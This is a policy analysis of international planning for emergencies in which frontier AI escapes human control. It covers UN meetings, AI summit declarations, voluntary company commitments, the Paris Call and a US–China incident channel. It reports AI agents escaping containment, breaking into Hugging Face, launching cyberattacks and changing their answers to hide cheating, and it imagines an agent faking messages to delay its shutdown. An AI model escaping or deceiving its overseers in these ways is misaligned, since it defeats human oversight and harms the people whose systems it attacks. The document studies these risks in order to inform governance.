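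France, which held the Council's presidency that month, instead convened a Council meeting for 23 September. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It took place nine weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Council can meet within hours when its members want to, but nobody had decided beforehand that such an event should trigger a meeting.

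Bengio spoke first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Bengio told the ambassadors that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

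Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Three days earlier, one of his company's agents had escaped containment again. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he wanted governments accountable to their people to shape the most important decisions, and he compared the moment to earlier times when rival countries had cooperated on a powerful new technology. Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for loss of control and misuse.

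The request for a common standard for loss of control comes closest of these to asking for a response procedure. The standard could be a rule on when a company must stop a model and which governments it must tell, but it could equally be a test of whether a model is likely to escape, which would be prevention rather than response. The companies already know enough to draft the first kind, and OpenAI adopted parts of one for itself after July, so they could have brought a draft.

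The foreign ministers of Britain and France supported the speakers, but the United States and China did not join them. Ed Miliband, for Britain, said the company heads were right when they told governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". He promised to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain leads that group of large economies in 2027, aiming for a single set of global standards. Jean-Noël Barrot, for France, compared AI to the atom and wanted international regulation.

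### The 135 leaders

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in November that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the September week, compared with three in 2017. He appears to be the only source for the figure. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) repeats it without explaining who counted as a leader or what counted as a concern.

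The increase is believable, because few people outside the field had used a modern AI system in 2017, and escapes had filled the news the summer before the 135 leaders spoke. If each leader represented a different member state, 135 would be about 70% of the membership. But the figure is best read as a measure of attention to AI, since it does not show how many of the leaders were worried about loss of control. Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine spoke of human control over machines with his country's war in mind, and many developing countries are more afraid of missing out on AI than of losing control of it. The 135 might also include leaders who mentioned AI only to deplore fake videos. A much smaller number of governments had endorsed a text about controlling frontier models.

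### The Finnish–Norwegian call

That text came out on 21 September, two days before the Council meeting. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had drawn it up in response to AI systems that circumvented tests and broke into real computers. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out three demands:

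- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN member states should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

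The last clause comes closer to a trigger than anything else in the UN's discussions, since it links an observable event to an action by governments. But the signatories did not say which capabilities they meant, who would measure them or what the states would do once they had met. A capability threshold is also better suited to prevention than to response, because a test may show that a model has crossed it months before anything goes wrong. An emergency can begin with a model below the threshold, if someone gives it too much access. An institution of this kind would need a second trigger based on what a system has done, such as copying itself to another country.

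The call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Some early reports gave other totals. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), for example, gave 21 countries. The original list included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. Britain and France were also missing, despite what their ministers told the Council that week. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed.

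### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres had wanted a summit, and two months later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. About 150 people were expected in person and online. Those expected included ministers from Norway and Finland, company representatives, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers left out military uses of AI and did not plan a negotiated outcome, so the summit could not commit governments to anything.

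Guterres used the occasion to ask member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to implement these measures. He wanted states to develop the framework within a year. Gill had already said that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their national systems.

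Most of the framework concerns prevention. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it also asks for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another. This request is the part most useful in an emergency. Reports of near misses are valuable because an escape that harms nobody can warn of a worse one. Prompt reports of actual incidents would help too. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI has confirmed its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A government that had heard of it at the time might have asked harder questions before July. However, Guterres's wording covers only learning from an incident afterwards, not receiving a call while it is happening.

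The summit's formal product was the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite its title, it mainly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to spend more on building AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and wanted stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), Finland's minister thought the summit had heeded the Finnish–Norwegian call.

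| Request | Who made it | What states had agreed by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| A risk management framework within a year, with independent oversight | Guterres | Nothing; he was asking for talks to begin |
| An institution that convenes states when capabilities cross a threshold | Finland, Norway and their co-signatories | 32 states had called for UN members to explore the idea |
| Sharing of serious incidents and near misses | Guterres; the co-signatories want shared reports of serious incidents | No common UN procedure |
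| More investment in AI capacity in poorer countries | The Bridgetown Call to Action | A call that binds nobody |

The emphasis on capacity is relevant to emergencies too. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A government without such a team could not find an escaped model in a local data centre, even if it had signed a UN agreement. If donors spent some of the new money on response teams, the Bridgetown Call could do more for emergency preparedness than another declaration about human control. But all the money could instead go to computing power, which the participants wanted to share through regional pools of AI chips.

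Mottley made the most concrete suggestion about emergencies. An interviewer asked her about an AI agent breaking into a Barbadian bank. She agreed that the frontier developer behind the agent should have to pay, and that Barbados should be able to block that developer's models with a "kill switch", which she wanted to make a condition of sale.

The switch would be useful if Barbadian hospitals or ministries used a model that had begun to misbehave, but it would not stop the attack on the bank. An agent running in an American data centre could attack whether or not Barbados was a customer, just as OpenAI's agents did not need Hugging Face to be a customer to break in. To stop such an agent, Barbados would have to reach someone at the developer or in the American government who could shut it down. For a small state, an agreement that someone there will respond is probably more useful than a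 switch of its own.

Guterres's deadline may also prove optimistic. In September 2025 he wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but on 24 November 2026, the day after Bridgetown, he was still urging states to start negotiating one. A voluntary framework should be easier to agree on than a treaty. However, he leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

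### The meaning of "control" in the November debate

Guterres made that appeal in a Security Council open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. He told the ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that India also asked for human oversight of AI in armed conflict.

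In debates like this one, "human control" usually means that a person decides whether to use force, which is a different problem from loss of control as governments have discussed it since Bletchley. An army that lets a weapon choose its own targets may still be able to switch it off at any moment, and an escaped coding agent that no one can switch off may never go near a weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have affected the Hugging Face break-in. UN members can therefore seem closer to planning for loss of control than they are when official statements endorse human control without specifying which kind.

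Guterres wanted countries to agree on baselines for frontier AI and on shared ways of assessing and checking its risks. He also wanted governments to hold AI companies as accountable as they hold the aviation, medical and nuclear industries, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These proposals were again preventive. The comparison with nuclear energy could have led him to propose preparing for accidents too, as countries with nuclear power stations do.

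### The states that object

The United States is the main opponent of UN oversight. In September, two months before the Bridgetown summit, President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". On 22 September he told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was more measured at the Security Council the next day. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", and that the United States wanted its partners to share in the benefits.

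Kratsios's objection is reasonable in that a new global institution could be slow, and states without frontier developers might use it to hold back those that have them. But he was objecting to constraints on development, and an agreement on whom to call when a model escapes would constrain development very little. American companies would be among the first to need such an agreement, and the United States could sign one without giving up its position on oversight. Licensing for frontier AI, which Bengio asked the Council to support, would require the United States to give up that position.

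China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against forming "a petty us-vs-them clique" and forcing others to take sides. He was objecting to technology blocs and to what he called "digital hegemony". Since 2025, China has promoted its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Fu also wanted countries to promote open-source models. These would give smaller states more independence from American and Chinese companies, but they would also be harder to shut down in an emergency, a problem none of the September proposals addressed.

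Some critics say the UN asks for too little. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the September speeches but wanted every country to introduce licensing, liability and market bans immediately, and to halt the most dangerous lines of development. Countries could pass such laws without waiting for a consensus among 193 states. But most countries have no frontier developer to license, and their main leverage is access to their markets.

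### The UN's level of planning

The UN is at the second of the four levels of planning, because its officials and many of its members mention loss of control and call for planning. This rating is slightly generous, since they mostly call for prevention. The UN is above the first level only because of the proposals to share incident reports, strengthen the institutions that respond to AI risks, and convene states when a threshold is reached.

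The United Nations has not reached the third level, which requires a written procedure or legal duty that covers AI. The Security Council could hold an emergency meeting about an escaped model under its ordinary rules, but those rules do not specify what evidence should prompt one or what the members should do next. The title of the NYU Center on International Cooperation's study of the Council and AI, *Aware but Unwired* (2026), describes this position well. A first written procedure could be short. Member states would need to name an office that takes calls about escaped models at any hour, decide what a government must report to it, and give it a current list of officials in each country who can have a data centre disconnected.

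## The AI summits and the network of government testing institutes

Outside the UN, governments have discussed frontier AI mainly at four summits: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The hosts invited the leading companies as well as ministers, which gave the summits an advantage over the UN because a response to an escaped model would need both. The Seoul summit came closest to using this advantage. The next two moved on to other subjects, and loss of control returned to the agenda only after the escapes of summer 2026, when France's president, Emmanuel Macron, held a separate meeting in Paris.

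### The four declarations

| Summit text | Who endorsed it | On losing control of AI | On responding to an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Nothing |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | A model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | Only a general appeal to "remedy adverse impacts" |
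| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Nothing | Nothing |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US and China | Nothing | Nothing |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed problems of control alongside deliberate misuse and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both accepted this wording, which was an achievement for a first meeting. But the countries planned to deal with such harm by studying the risks together and developing their own policies. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", without specifying when action would be appropriate. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they would monitor dangerous capabilities, but did not ask them to alert anyone if they found any.

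The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three government texts from the summit. The leaders' declaration does not mention loss of control, but the ministers' statement, issued the following day, describes models that evade oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. The ministers used this wording to describe which models might be too risky to build or release. It would also have made a good starting point for a trigger, because much of the conduct it describes is observable.

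They also agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, with proposals due before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this agreement as a first. TVC News reported that governments and companies had expected the Paris summit to define red lines for AI, but that it "went the other way".

The Paris statement focused on inclusive and sustainable AI. eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, said the statement ended the "Bletchley AI safety narrative" and shifted attention to nearer risks, such as those to jobs and consumers, and to the concentration of the AI market. The United States and Britain both refused to sign, apparently for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against "excessive regulation", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. Britain cited its national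 interest, and the prime minister's spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The New Delhi summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), no longer contains the words "safety" or "risk". Its short passage on security relies on "industry-led voluntary measures" and appropriate policy frameworks. The declaration refers to resilience mostly in connection with energy and infrastructure, and does not mention keeping hospitals open while an AI system is out of control.

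Of the four summit declarations, New Delhi's attracted the widest support. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations when the text came out, and the Indian ministry's list has since grown to 92. The declaration's omission of loss of control may partly explain this support, but most of these countries have no frontier developer and have good reason to care more about access to AI. The Indian hosts wrote a declaration for them, while nobody was writing the emergency procedure for loss of control.

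### How the Seoul company commitments work

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The commitments are voluntary. Their text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes a sequence of steps:

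1. The company sets thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless it had taken adequate precautions. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
2. It assesses how close a model is to a threshold before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
3. If the model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk that remains.
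4. It continues only if the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model copying itself to rented servers and continuing to run there in more than half of tests. A new model does this in 60% of tests. The company restricts the model's access to networks, repeats the tests and gets 5%, so it goes ahead. If every safeguard it tried had left the figure above 50%, its promise would have required it to stop.

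In this example the company chose the threshold, designed the test and judged that the network restrictions would hold outside the laboratory, all of which the commitments allow. They ask companies to take advice from their home governments only "as appropriate", and governments did not produce shared thresholds at the Paris summit that might have limited the companies' discretion.

Each company was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which is the part of the agreement that outsiders can check most easily. Several of the largest developers have published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. RAND researchers found in 2025 that the frameworks take different approaches, so one company might stop work on a model when another would not.

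It is much harder to tell whether companies have kept the promise to stop. The commitments provide for no inspector or penalty. A company may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, although it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. It may also change its approach if it explains why. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after agents had escaped. The pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop when it wants to, but only weak evidence that reaching a threshold would make it stop before an escape.

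The July escape also revealed a gap in the scheme. The companies promised to judge a model by the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, but OpenAI's agents escaped during a test for which the company had reduced those safeguards.

These commitments are about prevention because they govern whether a company builds or releases a model. A promise not to deploy a model is no use once it is running on someone else's servers. The companies did not promise to tell anyone about an escape, shut down a system already in operation or search for copies. They did promise "explicit processes" for a model that exceeds a threshold. A company could include an emergency procedure in those processes, but the companies committed only to rules on further development and deployment.

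The first of the new promises companies made at New Delhi in 2026 was about data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Such data may be useful to economists, but not for stopping an escaped agent.

### The network of testing institutes

The most lasting result of the Seoul summit may be the network of AI safety and security institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. Leaders of ten countries and the EU announced their "shared ambition" to create the network at the summit, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

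Members have since run joint tests. They began with a pilot on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, then compared how models behave in different languages, and in 2025 tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks. They did this largely to learn how to run the same test in several countries and get comparable results. Comparable results are useful in an emergency, because an institute that receives a worrying result from a foreign counterpart needs to know what it means.

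In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The change fits the shift away from safety at the Paris and New Delhi summits, but the new name also accurately describes what the network does.

The network's published remit does not include incident response. The Seoul statement that led to the network says its members "may" take steps including "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". An institute could do that by updating a database once a month. Bilateral agreements have not filled the gap either. In October 2026, after the summer's escapes, Britain and Canada renewed the partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists information on frontier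 risks and capabilities, good practice in evaluation, possible staff exchanges, coordinated evaluations, societal resilience and technical standards. An official could reasonably read "information on frontier risks" to include news of an escape, but the announcement gives no procedure for passing it on.

The institutes would be useful in such a procedure, since their staff understand the models and already know their foreign counterparts. They are less suited to running a response, because they generally cannot order a company to do anything, and companies might be less willing to give testers early access if the same people could shut them down. National cyber agencies have more experience of handling emergencies at any hour. It would make sense for them to lead and for the institutes to provide an expert on call. The network would also need some connection to China, whose developers produce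 many of the strongest open-weight models.

National preparations have the same weakness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports an assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. Most of the countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response and cross-border exercises were among the most obvious gaps. The assessment relied on public information up to the end of August, so it would have missed any secret plans, though these are of limited use to foreign governments that have to help carry them out.

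### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron's meeting took place at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, two weeks before the UN's summit in Bridgetown. About 50 people took part, many by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security explicitly mentions "loss of control", which none of the four summit declarations had done.

The published copies of the declaration differ on who signed and slightly in wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. Canada noted that the declaration was still open to new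 endorsements, so the three extra governments probably joined later. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy does not.

The Call's most useful promise is that developers will have mechanisms to halt their models, "including during training and internal use". The Seoul commitments had no such promise, and it matters because the escapes of July and September both happened inside a developer, before any release. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, so a commitment to have a working one is useful, but it would be more useful if the signatories had also promised to test their switches regularly. The commitment covers only operations within the developers' control, so it doesn't apply to an escaped copy or to open-weight models that other people are running.

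Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reported that Macron's priorities were faster alerts about serious incidents, independent public assessments of advanced models, and accountability for developers. On alerts, the Call states that governments, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and that rapid alerts are "essential". The detail is much weaker. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious "AI control incidents" and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which leaves open whether they need a system for sharing alerts.

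OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Call, so the events of July are a fair test of it. The signatories want to share warning signs as well as incidents. On that basis, OpenAI could have told other companies in May that its agents had reached the internet without permission, and Hugging Face might have recognised its intruders sooner. But the Call does not specify how serious an event has to be to be reported, how quickly a company must report it, which office should receive the report or what a government should do next. A promise to tell outsiders would also have achieved little without better reporting inside OpenAI.

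*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks enforcement power. The article also points out that the signatories set no shared risk limits. The criticism is largely fair, because developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and a company that breaks its word faces no penalty under the Call. Macron said that he had obtained commitments from everyone and that his aim was progress with safety guaranteed by each participant's commitment, which is a lot to expect from voluntary promises after the summer of 2026.

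A better defence of the Call is that it leaves enforcement to national law. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. A government that passes a strong law could therefore hold companies to promises they have already made in public, but this part of the Call adds very little in countries without such a law.

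The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, so the US government was at least willing to listen. The two governments' absence matters more for alerts than for safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and in an emergency either might hesitate to brief French or Dutch officials before the US government had agreed. The group would also have no agreed way to receive an alert about an escaped Chinese model.

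### The summits on the four levels of planning

The Bletchley and Seoul summits are at the first level of planning because governments named the risk but did not call for an emergency procedure. Seoul is harder to classify because the companies' thresholds and stopping rules are more detailed than anything in the governments' texts. But the levels measure planning for an emergency, and a rule about when to withhold a model does not cover what to do after it escapes. The 2025 Paris declaration and the New Delhi declaration do not reach the first level.

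The Paris Call is at the second level. Its signatories want rapid alerts, shutdown mechanisms that work and a common way of classifying incidents, all of which belong in a response plan. A company could reach the third level on its own by turning the shutdown promise into a written procedure. To get there, the governments would need at least an agreed classification and a list of people to call. They have not set a date for deciding whether they want a cooperation mechanism.

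## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China did not join the Paris Call, but they began discussing AI with each other in 2024 and resumed after a gap of more than two years. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their agreement on the channel is one sentence long, and neither government has published rules for using it.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

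President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American side explained its approach to AI safety, raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and affirmed that lines of communication on AI risk need to be open. The Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), says China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither account mentions loss of control or what the two governments would do in an emergency.

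The newsletter Geopolitechs reported that the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, while technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side. Its article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, while the United States saw them as risk management. A diplomat who handles relations with Washington can sustain a dialogue but is poorly placed to judge technical questions about loss of control, such as whether a model has copied itself to a data centre.

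Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

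China's first account has almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons as the American account. But it leaves out two other American points, on addressing the risks of AI systems and on developing military AI prudently, as the full texts in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* show. A foreign ministry spokesperson added both the next day, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Both governments have therefore put the understanding in writing, but only as matching sentences in separate statements.

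If both governments keep to the agreement, an AI system that escapes control cannot launch a nuclear weapon on its own authority. It could still mislead the people who decide, for example by corrupting the data they rely on. The two presidents did not agree on how to check compliance or whom to call if something went wrong.

### The agreement of September 2026

A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the dialogue. The two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after Geneva. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems.

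Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, speaking in general terms about AI development and governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, but Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "non-state actors". He was describing the risk of the wrong people obtaining a model, and did not mention models escaping by themselves.

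The American idea had changed by the time Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. After about eight hours of talks, mostly on trade, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that reach "a national security level", according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) says only that the two sides discussed AI.

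Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and by 26 September both governments had published lists of what they had agreed. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. The two countries would establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", meet next in November and "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the new term, though the Chinese government did not use it.

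The change from a "notification mechanism" to a "communication channel" may matter more than the difference in name, which is harmless if everyone knows what is meant. A notification mechanism implies that each government is expected to tell the other about certain events, while a channel only allows them to do so. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what the two sides would tell each other.

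It is also unclear whether both governments had loss of control in mind. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). People commit misuse and abuse, so an agent that escaped from a test without anyone's instructions might not count. However, Xi urged at the summit that AI stay under human control, and Wang repeated the point in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China would probably accept a definition of "incident" that covered both misuse and loss of control.

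### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. In public, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address its security risks and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

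Back in Washington the next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

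The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the one reached in Lima because it covers every military decision, not just nuclear ones. It is also less well documented, since reports of it rely on Bessent's interview, whereas both governments published what they had agreed in Lima. The word "involved" could mean that a general approves each strike or that a technician watches a screen. Neither understanding would help with a civilian AI agent that has escaped from a company, and the published accounts of the Shenzhen talks add no rules for the incident channel.

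### What an incident channel would need

The fullest public proposal is *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published shortly before the September talks. It recommends a standing body that would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model this body on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. They believe such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

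Suppose an American developer discovers that one of its AI agents has copied a model to rented machines in Shanghai, and the US government wants those machines switched off within hours.

Cooperation between the two countries on escaped AI first needs an office in China that answers at any hour and can order a cloud company to act. The United States needs an office with similar powers, because the next escape could be from China into American systems. Both offices depend on companies in their own countries reporting escapes quickly. In July, OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI knew, so the US government could not have notified anyone that the agents were American.

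The two offices also need to agree on what to report. Bessent's "national security level" is a poor trigger because nobody can tell early on whether an incident has reached it. It would be better to list observable events, such as an AI system running without permission on computers in the other country, or an autonomous attack that neither side can explain. The list should be short, because an office that receives calls about minor incidents, such as a chatbot misbehaving, will soon stop treating the calls as urgent.

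Then the Chinese duty officer has to know that the call is genuine. AI can imitate a voice or an official's writing, and a capable agent might try to delay its own shutdown with a false message. The two governments could exchange codes in person, use equipment separate from the networks an agent might have entered, and send test messages regularly. Authentication confirms who sent a message, but the message may still be false. A government caught hacking could blame an escaped model, and a government whose model really had escaped might not be believed. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (CISS) warns that other governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. Sharing logs or visibly shutting down the systems that caused the trouble would make an honest explanation more credible.

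Protecting secrets may be the hardest part. The first message could give only the accounts and addresses involved, how to recognise the program and what to disconnect, without revealing how the developer trained the model. But in this example the model's weights are already on a disk in Shanghai. The US government might delay the call because it would be asking its main rival to delete one of America's most valuable models without studying it first. The two sides could agree in advance to switch off any machine running an escaped model and seal its disks until they agreed what to do with them. Neither side could be sure that the other had not copied the model, but leaving it running in Shanghai would not prevent copying either.

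### The comparison with the nuclear hotline

Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, a link for written messages set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Its main purpose was to let leaders explain their intentions before a misunderstanding led to war. The comparison holds for an AI incident that looks like a deliberate attack, because the most urgent message would be that nobody ordered it.

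In other ways an escaped AI system is a different kind of problem:

| | Nuclear hotline | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the dangerous system | The two governments | Mostly private companies, or anyone at all for an open-weight model |
| How people learn of an incident | A launch or explosion is hard to miss | It may take days to trace an intrusion to its source |
| What the caller wants | To be believed | To be believed, and for the other side to find and stop any copies |
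| Who has to act | Leaders and their armed forces | Developers and cloud companies, perhaps in other countries too |

These differences suggest that two later agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are more useful models than a telephone line between presidents. In 1971 each side agreed to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. In 1987 they agreed to open centres where permanent staff would exchange notifications in set formats. A duty to report "unexplained" incidents would suit AI well, because it would apply before anyone knows whose system is responsible.

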